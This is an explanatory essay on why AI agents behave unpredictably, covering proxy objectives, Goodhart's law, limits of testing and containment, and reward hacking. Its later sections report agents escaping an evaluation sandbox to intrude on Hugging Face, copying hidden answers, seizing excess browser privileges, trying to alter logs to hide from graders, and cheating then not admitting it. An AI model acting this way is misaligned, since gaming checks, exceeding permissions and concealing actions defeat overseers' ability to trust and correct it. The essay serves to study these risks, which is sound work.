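# Unpredictable AI systems and human control: narrow optimisation, the comparison with algorithmic trading, and keeping agents correctable

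## The claim and the systems it is about

An AI agent is an AI model that is given a goal and tools, and then chooses and carries out a series of actions with little human direction. Businesses use agents to write software, answer customers and keep records. The person in charge sets the goal but not the method, so an agent can use a method that the person would have ruled out if they had thought of it. People working on AI safety have long asked how often this happens, how much harm it can do and whether people can still step in. These questions have become practical as agents have come into use for ordinary work.

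A compact statement of the worry is the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Rise Of Unpredictable AI* (2025), three paragraphs that the foundation, an American non-profit concerned with the dangers of new technology, put on its blog on 1 January 2025. The central claim is that systems designed for seemingly harmless tasks "can produce unforeseen outcomes when granted enough autonomy". The post then turns to financial markets, where trading algorithms set off flash crashes, very fast and deep falls in prices followed by a quick recovery (in the best-known one, on 6 May 2010, nearly $1 trillion of US share value vanished within minutes, as Goehmann (2025) recounts in *AI and the stock market*). It begins with the words "This behavior" and contains no description of the behaviour, so readers have only the general claim to go on. Set out as an argument, it runs more or less like this:

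1. An AI system that pursues a narrow, harmless-looking task can bring about outcomes that nobody foresaw.
2. Trading algorithms did the same in financial markets, and modern AI systems resemble them in the respects that matter.
3. So, without robust controls, modern AI systems could do comparable damage.

The claim that narrow optimisation can yield unforeseen outcomes is weak, because a single good example would make it true. People need to know how often such outcomes occur, under what conditions, and whether someone who had thought about the task for an hour would have foreseen them.

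The comparison with algorithmic trading could fail even if AI agents surprise their makers every day, because the surprises might arise in a quite different way. The Lifeboat Foundation's wording makes the comparison harder to judge, because its claim about AI concerns autonomy, while its claim about markets is mostly that the crashes came too fast for anyone to correct. Speed and autonomy are separate properties. A program that sells shares within a thousandth of a second by a fixed rule has hardly any autonomy, and an agent can have plenty of it while taking an afternoon to sort somebody's files.

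Finally, the argument is of little practical use until someone specifies what "robust controls" would keep an agent correctable, meaning that the people responsible can stop, change or retrain it and that it does not work against them. A company would want a reliable way to halt its agents even if they rarely surprised anyone and had nothing in common with trading programs.

### From a fixed program to an agent

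Suppose an office manager has a 400-row spreadsheet of staff expenses with three amounts missing. The receipts are somewhere in a shared folder, the bank statement gives the correct total, and the manager wants the sheet finished by five o'clock.

A fixed program follows rules that a programmer wrote. A spreadsheet macro, for example, might add up a column and colour the empty cells red. If a colleague has typed "forty pounds" where the macro needs a number, the macro skips the row or stops. A programmer can then find the line responsible and change it.

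A language model, the kind of AI model behind today's chatbots and agents, has no such lines. Programmers write a learning procedure, which produces what *AI models are unpredictable digital brains*, by the campaign group PauseAI, describes as an opaque and unfathomably large set of numbers. The word "unpredictable" claims more than this opacity supports, since people predict what models will do well enough to build products on them. But the opacity itself is hardly in dispute. Nobody can read the numbers and find the rule by which the model will treat "forty pounds".

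Used as a chatbot, the model takes in text and returns text. The manager pastes in some rows, asks what is wrong with them, reads the answer and decides what to do. The model's mistakes get into the spreadsheet only if the manager enters them.

An agent puts the same kind of model inside a loop. An ordinary program sends the model the goal ("finish the expenses sheet"), a list of tools (open a file, edit a cell, search a folder, send an email) and a record of everything so far. The model returns text, which may contain a request to use one of the tools. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model. The loop repeats until the model returns a final message or the program reaches a limit on time or cost. Exame's *Gartner prevê explosão de agentes de IA nas empresas* (2026) describes a similar office agent that can look up information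 in internal systems, organise it in a spreadsheet, prepare a report and, with the right permissions, update records and send messages.

An AI agent needs the right skill, tools and permissions to do "anything someone could do on a computer," the range a commentary in Fortune (2026) claims for agents. An agent that can read the receipts folder but has no email tool cannot email anyone, at least not by the intended route. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* distinguishes agents from question-answering models partly by range of action and partly by reliability. Its definition includes some degree of trust, since an agentic system must be reliable enough that a reasonable user could, in certain defined circumstances, trust it to act on complex goals.

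Skill alone does not make a system an agent. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport gives the example of AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that predicts how proteins fold. Its abilities are remarkable, but nobody fears that it will go rogue. It produces a predicted structure, and people decide what to do with it.

Autonomy is also a matter of degree. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* sorts agents into five levels by the user's role. The manager might approve every change to the sheet, step in only when the agent asks for help, or see nothing until the finished file arrives. The model could be identical in all these cases, so its autonomy depends a great deal on how people choose to use it.

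Many current models also write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before acting. For the expenses sheet, a model might write that three amounts are missing, that the folder probably holds the receipts, and that it should search there first. An article in the AI Incident Database describes one version, a "scratchpad", as a text box that gives researchers a window into the model's reasoning. The chain of thought is an obvious place for a supervisor to look, but it is also text generated by the model, and researchers have to test how closely it matches the process that produces the action.

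### Scores, training and tests

The manager can easily recognise a finished sheet, but "finished" is hard for a computer to measure. So suppose the manager's firm writes an automatic check that passes the sheet if no cell is empty and the column adds up to the total on the bank statement. That check is a proxy objective, a measurable score that stands in for what people want, which here is a true record of what three colleagues spent.

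An optimiser is a system that searches for whatever scores highest on a given measure. Let *V*(*x*) be the value of a sheet *x* to the manager and *S*(*x*) its score on the check. The optimiser looks for the *x* with the highest *S*(*x*), and *V* appears nowhere in its instructions. How much this matters depends on how many bad sheets get a top score, which we can count in this example. If the 397 known amounts fall short of the bank total by £412.60, any three amounts that add up to £412.60 will pass. Counting in whole pence, with at least a penny in each cell, there are about 851 million ways to fill the three cells. Only one is correct, but the check gives them all the same score. If anything else affects which one the optimiser picks, it is likely to be effort, and typing in three invented numbers takes less effort than finding three receipts.

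The firm could tighten the check, for instance by requiring a receipt for every row. This would rule out most false sheets, but a sheet with the wrong receipt attached, or the same receipt attached twice, would still pass.

Agents are optimised mainly through reinforcement learning, training in which actions that earn reward become more likely. A developer collects many practice tasks, here perhaps thousands of incomplete spreadsheets, and has the model attempt each one many times, with different results because its output is partly random. A grader, often just a program, scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make whatever it did in the better attempts more likely. In one common scheme, each attempt's weight in this adjustment is its score minus the average score for that task. If a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and 4 of 16 attempts pass,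 the average is 0.25, so each pass gets a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. An attempt that passed by inventing three numbers gets the same +0.75 as one that found the receipts.

The training procedure optimises that score, but the finished agent does not necessarily do so. The agent is a model with certain tendencies, and when it is used in the manager's office there may be no score at all, only the instruction "finish the expenses sheet". If it learned to invent numbers in the practice spreadsheets, whether it would also invent them in the real one is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models.

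The method also suits some kinds of work better than others. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. For example, a program can check whether a column of expenses adds up more easily than whether the expenses were reasonable.

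Before the firm gives an agent access to real accounts, it will probably want to run an evaluation, a test in which people set the system tasks under controlled conditions and score what it does. Developers usually run these tests in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep the agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. For the expenses task, the sandbox might hold a copy of the spreadsheet, a folder of made-up receipts and an email tool that logs messages instead of sending them. The tester knows the three correct amounts, so they can see at once whether the agent found them or made them up.

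The words "meant to" matter in that definition. People build a sandbox out of specific barriers, and they often leave a gap or two on purpose, such as a connection for downloading software. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, as Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* recounts.

### How long agents work, and how many there are

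The usual measure of how much an agent can do unaided comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time that humans typically take over tasks that a model completes half the time. It measures human working time, not how long the agent runs, and an agent with a five-hour horizon fails at about half of the tasks of that length. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a January episode of the AXRP podcast with one of METR's researchers, gave the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Drawing on reporting by The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models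 such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The new test suite contains longer and more open-ended tasks than the old one, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but a rise from five hours to forty in under a year is about what that rate of doubling would give.

Figures from inside companies are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working on their own succeeded at 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If METR's figure of a working week is the task length at which agents succeed half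 the time, as its headline figures usually are, the gap between the two measures is roughly tenfold. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes the gap as evidence that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do, because benchmark builders pick tasks that a machine can mark and real work is messier. That seems right as an explanation of why the numbers differ, but it does less to show which of them matters here. On either measure, agents now often complete several hours' worth of human work with nobody directing the steps, and the share is rising.

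The number of AI agents depends on what one counts. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts each continuously running session of a model as one agent, and estimates that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. This is an estimate of capacity, and it leaves open whether there will be enough work for that many agents. Exame reports a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that the average Fortune 500 company will go from fewer than 15 agents in 2025 to more than 150,000 in 2028. IT Brew's *AI agents learned to talk big in 2026* (2026) puts the current number at thousands in some organisations.

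Most companies do not yet use several agents in a coordinated way at scale. In a Deloitte survey of 501 executives, which Inc. Russia summarises, about 15% said their companies did, 43% were expanding their use of agents and 42% were testing a small number. Companies are also more cautious about delegating decisions than about delegating work. Tata Consultancy Services surveyed more than 1,300 executives in 25 countries and found that only 10% of organisations let agents make decisions across several business functions without a person's approval, according to Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*.

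## What it means to call an AI system unpredictable

The office manager who hands the expenses sheet to an agent may be unable to say:

- what the agent will do next, for instance whether it will open the receipts folder or the bank statement;
- how the job will turn out, that is, whether the sheet will be complete and correct by five o'clock;
- how the agent will behave in conditions that nobody has tried, such as a folder of receipts in Hungarian;
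- what will happen when many agents work at once, say when forty departments' agents all query the accounts system on the last day of the month.

People use "unpredictable" for all of these, and it is easy to confuse them. When the Lifeboat Foundation worries about "unforeseen outcomes", it means how the job turns out. Some of the best-known theory covers only the agent's next action, which usually matters much less.

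Some of the uncertainty about the next action is trivial. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points out that a model's outputs are partly random, so the same input can produce different outputs. Two runs may open the folders in a different order and still end with the same sheet. The essay gives more weight to abilities that emerge unexpectedly in training, because then people don't know even what types of things a system can do.

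### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

In chess, an observer can predict the outcome of a game without being able to predict the next move. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the example of Garry Kasparov in *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. Yudkowsky cannot say which move Kasparov will play, and would guess the same move for a lesser grandmaster in the same position. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction that Kasparov will win the game.

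Suppose a novice playing against a strong chess program can guess its next move one time in three. Over a game of 40 moves, the chance of guessing them all is 1 in 3<sup>40</sup>, or about one in 12 billion billion, but the novice can still be almost certain of losing.

If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in 1997, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. As Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains, its programmers lost the ability to predict its moves when they made it better at chess than they were, but they still knew that it would try to win. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds that as we become more confident of a program's strength, we become more certain of the result and less certain of its next move.

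Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the idea into a proof about systems smarter than any person. If a person could accurately predict such a system's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and so would be as smart as the system, which contradicts the assumption that the system is smarter. Under this proof, an unaided person cannot foresee every decision but might still foresee many, and Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. A computer can also help, since someone who runs a second copy of a chess program with the same settings can often read off its next move without being any good at chess.

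Unpredictability also does not show that a system is clever or dangerous. A chess beginner who moves at random will lose, even though the moves are as hard to predict as Kasparov's.

We can sometimes predict an outcome without predicting the steps that lead to it. In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives a visitor to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor cannot predict a single turn but confidently predicts the arrival, assuming that the friend wants the visitor to catch the flight, plans well enough and knows the roads. With AI agents, the assumption about what the agent wants is often the doubtful one. If training has made the manager's agent good at passing the firm's automatic check, we can safely predict that the sheet will pass, but we can infer little from that about whether the three missing amounts are true.

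In chess, winning is more or less all that anyone wants from a program, and its moves can't damage anything else. In ordinary work, it also matters how an agent reaches its goal. Yampolskiy argues that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that most of them have bad side effects, so a correct prediction that the agent will finish the job may not be very reassuring.

The chess reasoning is even less useful when many systems interact. Kasparov's win is predictable because one skilled player is working towards it. When forty agents with different tasks share an accounts system, perhaps none of them is working towards the combined result. Yampolskiy quotes the researchers Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian, who hold that some behaviours of complex agents appear only when the agents interact with the world and with other agents.

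Interaction can make a system unpredictable even when its parts are simple and its rules are known. Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, considers an idealised pinball that bounces without friction among fixed disks on a flat table. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, the uncertainty has grown by a factor of about 244 million, so an initial error the width of an atom has become as large as the disks. Trading algorithms raise the question of predictability in practice, because each one responds to prices that the others move.

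### The argument from the halting problem

A much stronger claim is that nobody could ever write a program that reliably checks whether an AI system is safe. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, base their argument for it on the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every program and every input.

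To see why, suppose such a predictor existed. Someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite. The program loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Whichever answer the predictor gives is therefore wrong. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the predictor to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails as soon as one author reads the entry and does the reverse.

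Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm-checker would solve the halting problem. The steps are as follows.

1. Suppose that there is a program Harm(*R*, *D*) that takes any program *R* and any input *D*, always finishes, and answers correctly whether running *R* on *D* will harm humans.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. *T* is a pure calculation with no connection to the outside world, so running it harms nobody.
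3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, with two instructions: run *T* on *I*, and when that has finished, carry out a procedure that harms people.
4. If *T* stops, HaltHarm goes on to do the harm. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never reaches its second instruction. So HaltHarm does harm if and only if *T* stops.
5. Give HaltHarm to the harm-checker, which examines it without letting it affect the world. The answer "harmful" means that *T* stops, and "harmless" means that it runs forever.
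6. The checker would therefore settle the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

A control program that lets another program run if and only if that program is harmless would need this checker, so perfect containment in that sense is impossible too.

The proof is correct, but it applies to far more than superintelligence. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, traces its core to a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice showed that no program can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. For example, no program can decide for every program whether it ever outputs the letter X, yet engineers have written a great deal of dependable software.

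It is possible to predict what a particular program will do, even though no procedure can do this for every program. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes, which is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection. They assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, so questions about this one machine include the questions about all programs. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This doesn't describe today's agents well, since many of them write and run new programs as part of their ordinary work. But CSER also argues, more convincingly, that a capable system runs programs for a reason, and that those will mostly be programs that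 finish and help with the task. A firm needs to know about the programs its agent is likely to run, and very few of them will resemble HaltHarm.

The theorem also concerns a checker that gives the right answer every time. A firm could instead use one that clears only the programs it can establish are harmless and rejects the rest. Alfonseca and colleagues write that in practice we must accept some error rate above zero, however small, but their proof allows all of those errors to be false alarms. A checker that rejects every program makes only false alarms, though it would be useless. The theorem does imply that any checker that always finishes and never clears a harmful program will reject some harmless ones, but how many useful programs it would reject is a practical question.

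HaltHarm is a problem only because *T* might run forever. If every program must stop after a million steps, a checker can simulate those steps and see what happens. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary neural network always stops, because it does a fixed amount of calculation for each output. If its input is *L* bits long, there are 2<sup>*L*</sup> possible inputs, and someone could in principle test them all.

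This is hopeless in practice, because a spreadsheet of 10,000 characters, at eight bits each, is one of 2<sup>80,000</sup> possible inputs, a number with more than 24,000 digits. The paper's earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains that the loop that turns a model into an agent also brings back the possibility of running forever. A counter that halts the loop after a set number of steps removes that possibility, and the expenses agent already has such a limit, on time or cost. But an agent can do a lot of harm in ten minutes, and a checker would still need a definition of harm. The proof takes that definition as given, though the need for one is probably a bigger obstacle than anything in computability theory.

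*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) extends the argument to groups of agents. It argues that nobody can fully control a group by putting a coordinator in charge, because the coordinator would be another agent with the same problem. The same replies apply to this as a claim about perfect control of arbitrary agents. In the paper's experiment, language models held ten debates on ethical topics while provocateurs tried to shift their opinions. Proprietary models seldom changed their opinions, while open models often did. But the proprietary models faced a human provocateur and the open ones faced two other models, so the provocateurs may explain the difference. Either way, an experiment on how easily models change their opinions has little bearing on a theorem.

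### What testing can establish

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, Arvan (2025) argues that no amount of testing could be enough to show that a model is safe. People can give a language model an endless variety of prompts and put it in endlessly varied situations, and any set of tests covers a tiny fraction of them.

Arvan, a philosopher, compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell humans the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Every test result before that date fits both rules. Arvan concludes that researchers cannot find out which rule a model has learned until it is too late, and that studying the model's internal workings does not help, because that evidence is also finite.

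This seems to be a sound argument against certainty, but it would apply to nearly everything. Every observation of aspirin so far fits the rule that it relieves headaches until next Tuesday and then causes them. We do not take this rule seriously, partly because we know something about how aspirin works, and nothing in that mechanism depends on the date. A model that followed Arvan's second rule would need some internal mechanism for detecting when to change its behaviour, and researchers could find evidence for or against one, even if they could never be certain.

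Testing can also show roughly how likely a failure is. If a million conversations drawn at random from ordinary use contain no failure, the true failure rate is very likely below about three in a million. A service with a billion conversations a day might still have 3,000 failures a day, but its owner would know the rough scale.

The most important condition here is "drawn at random from ordinary use", and Arvan has a real point about it. Unlike aspirin, which cannot detect whether it is being taken in a clinical trial or at home, models can often distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently. Arvan adds that no test so far has shown how a model would behave with actual power over critical infrastructure.

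In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) tested how well they could predict how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader measured how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from forbidden sexual content to deceiving the user about the use of tools. The researchers treated each rate as a forecast and compared it with the rate after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They fixed the forecasts for the newest model, GPT-5.4, after its release but before looking at the real figures.

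When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. One of OpenAI's usual tests, which uses prompts that have caused trouble before, covers only forbidden content. In those categories, the simulation was right 92% of the time and that test 54%, little better than chance. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

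That correlation probably overstates the method's accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour stay common and others stay rare from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the rates would not change worked about as well overall. The simulation was closer than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories. Rates had changed appreciably in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in 8 of those. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

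The simulation looked much less like a test than conventional tests did. When the researchers asked a model to classify records of conversations and tasks, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that change. To simulate them, the team used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with a coding agent and had another model generate the tools' responses. When that model had a copy of the code, past tool responses and other aids, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance.

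Simulations can still easily miss rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also give a new model few chances to do things that the old one could not, so Arvan's example of power over infrastructure still holds.

### Safety without prediction

People can be safe from a system they cannot predict if something limits what it can do. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) returns to the novice at the chessboard, who cannot imagine every move a strong program might play but knows it will not knock over the board, because it can only output moves. Similarly, nobody can predict the path of a real pinball very far ahead, but the glass keeps it in the machine.

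The manager could let the expenses agent only read the receipts and edit a copy of the sheet. If those permissions hold, the agent will not email the client list, whatever it has learned and however odd the receipts are. Melo and colleagues propose a similar restriction on a model's outputs, in which a separate program, the judge, examines each output and substitutes a harmless one if it fails. This works for any model that always stops, even if nobody understands its internal numbers. Arvan similarly proposes that we control AI as we control people, through police, military and social practices that deter and correct misbehaviour.

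So the theoretical limits on prediction do not rule out safe use, but they make it depend heavily on the bounds. Bounds can fail, as they did when OpenAI's agents got out of their evaluation in July 2026, or they can hold and still permit the wrong thing. Melo and colleagues concede that the main difficulty with their filter is defining the judge. If the firm used its automatic check as the judge, three invented amounts would pass. The difficulty grows with every useful tool the agent is given. An agent that can email the finished sheet to the accountant can also email the payroll to a stranger, and a rule that allows only the accountant's address still does not settle which files the agent may attach.

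## How a narrow objective leads to behaviour nobody asked for

An expenses sheet can pass the firm's automatic check without being true, and a stricter check would probably narrow that gap without closing it.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that even a perfect check would not be enough. Developers train a model of limited size on a limited set of practice tasks, and the training procedure finds only an approximately best solution, so the finished model will almost surely differ from whatever would score best in the real world. In their example, a vision model trained to recognise insects in natural photographs learns to associate leaves with insects, and may fail when an insect appears on an unusual background. Similarly, if every practice folder listed its receipts in the same order as the rows, the expenses agent might learn to match them by position, score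 perfectly in training and then put the wrong amounts in the manager's sheet if the real receipts are in a different order.

Reward hacking differs from an honest mistake because the agent gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. This is possible only when the agent can raise its score without doing the work.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) describes four ways this happens, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

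In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest score also selects for errors that raised the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing a basketball team by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant write the score as *M* = *G* + noise, where *G* is the real goal. If *G* and the noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, candidates who score 10 points above average on *M* are, on average, only 5 points above average on *G*. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but it does fairly little harm because the top scorer is still the best choice given the scores.

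Extremal Goodhart occurs when a very high score comes from conditions in which the old relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings stop tracking the damage a storm does. People who have recorded only ordinary winds have no data that would show this.

In causal Goodhart, somebody acts on the measure and breaks its link with the goal. A teacher who alters pupils' test scores raises the scores without teaching them anything. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a subtler case in language models. Longer answers may tend to be better because informative answers need more words, but a model that learns to write more to get higher scores from an automatic grader does not become more informative.

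Adversarial Goodhart involves somebody else with goals of their own. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. Gao and colleagues did not expect this form in their 2022 experiments because their models were not capable enough to manipulate a grader on purpose. By 2026, OpenAI was finding models that tried to erase or alter records of their own work to hide from an automatic grader how they had got an answer. None of the attempts the company observed changed the logs its graders read.

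The harm a strong search does depends on how the errors in the measure are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also treats the score as the goal plus an error. It finds only a weak effect if the errors follow a bell curve, as in the basketball example. If very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, higher scores go with worse results among the top scores.

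Maier and colleagues think that this bad case is plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, since nobody has shown that the errors are mild and nobody can predict when further optimisation will start to do harm. Cheating is a better reason to expect huge errors than ignorance about their size, because a sheet with three invented amounts gets full marks even though it is worthless.

### How a larger search finds more cheats

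Suppose an optimiser generates plans for a task at random, and one plan in 10,000 gets full marks by cheating. The chance that at least one of *n* plans does this is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Plans searched | Chance of finding a cheat |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

The optimiser is the same in every row and has no wish to cheat. Only the number of plans has changed.

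Whether the optimiser uses a cheat it has found depends on the alternatives. If the best honest plan earns 90 marks out of 100 and a cheat earns full marks, the optimiser will choose the cheat every time it finds one. If honest plans can also earn full marks, the outcome depends on which kind is more common. When one plan in 10,000 is a successful cheat and one in ten succeeds honestly, as on an easy task, honest successes outnumber cheats by 1,000 to 1, so an optimiser that takes the first perfect score will almost always end up with an honest plan. If the task is so hard that only one plan in a million succeeds honestly, cheats outnumber honest successes by 100 to 1, and if no honest plan can succeed, every perfect score comes from a cheat.

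So more search raises the chance of cheating mainly where honest success is rare or earns a lower score than cheating. If AI agents resemble this optimiser at all, the same should be true of them, and researchers can test whether it is.

Reinforcement learning also makes a successful cheat more common over time. In the earlier example, four of 16 practice attempts passed, and each got a weight of +0.75. If only one of the 16 passes, and it does so by cheating, it gets a weight of about +0.94, so training reinforces it more strongly than if others had also passed. If one attempt in 10,000 is a cheat at the start, a million training attempts would contain about 100 cheats to reinforce.

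### Cheating that training rewarded

This is an old problem. In 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, and it learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In 2024, the Tokyo company Sakana AI described a run of its AI Scientist, a system that carries out experiments and writes papers about them. The experiments took too long, and the system was supposed to make them faster, but it tried to extend the time limit in its own code instead.

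Ten years after the boat exploited the rules of a game, OpenAI's agents were exploiting weaknesses in the computers the company trained them on. After the intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI searched the records of past training runs for similar behaviour.

One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send test inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with those of its own version. A flaw in the set-up also let it reach where OpenAI kept the library. The agent wrote in its chain of thought that there might be a problem with the integrity of the grading, then wrote that it just needed to solve the task. It copied the original into its answer and received a high reward.

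Another agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site and make the post's "updated" time read exactly noon on 22 April 2025. The site's interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored the machine and found that its browser had far more privileges than the task needed. It used them to take full control and change the time, and training rewarded this as well.

OpenAI tries to repair broken tasks like this one, but it concedes that some get through in training runs of this size. An agent gets no marks for giving up on a broken task, but it can get full marks by breaking out of the set-up. Most of the cheating OpenAI found was more mundane, such as looking up answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI also points out that people often want an agent to find shortcuts. A programmer who finds an existing solution online and uses it may be doing a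 good job, so it is hard to decide during training which shortcuts count as cheating.

OpenAI found that probing of out-of-bounds infrastructure became more common over one of the training runs that produced the model behind most of the July intrusion. One would expect this if the rewards were teaching the habit, but the model was also becoming more capable, so it may simply have noticed more openings. OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed to the model's later behaviour. It measured the trend by reading chains of thought afterwards, so some of the increase could reflect a change in what the model wrote down rather than in what it did.

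### How often current models cheat

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or against the rules and reaches a goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The model need not intend to deceive. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to break into a simulated system to find a hidden string of characters, and the rules limit what it may attack.

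In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an automatic monitor reviewed the reasoning and actions in each run. All five models tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI treats these as minimum rates because the monitor may have missed some cases.

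The models did not consistently admit to cheating when AISI asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

AISI found no clear trend in cheating with capability and concluded that the details of training matter a great deal. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) is consistent with this, reporting cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models still completed 86.2% and 88.5% of their tasks, so models evidently don't need to cheat to perform well, at least on tasks they can mostly solve.

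The evidence also supports the prediction about hard tasks. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave recent coding models, among them Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, 20 repair and improvement tasks from three large open-source projects. Gui removed later versions of the code from each project's history, cut off the network and let the models read files but not change them. There was no ready-made answer to find, but nearly every model searched for one, typically after an honest attempt had stalled. They searched the project's history, then deeper layers of its storage and finally the whole disk. On the easier problems, they rarely looked for a ready-made answer.

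Gui argues that this is a shortcut the models learned in training environments where the answers did leak. That would explain why they kept looking even though it never helped. But the experiment did not examine how developers had trained the models, and a resourceful engineer with no other ideas might also look around. Gui's most serious category even includes listing the software installed on the machine, which people often do for innocent reasons.

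In one AISI test, a setup mistake made the task impossible for any model to solve. The model being tested wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

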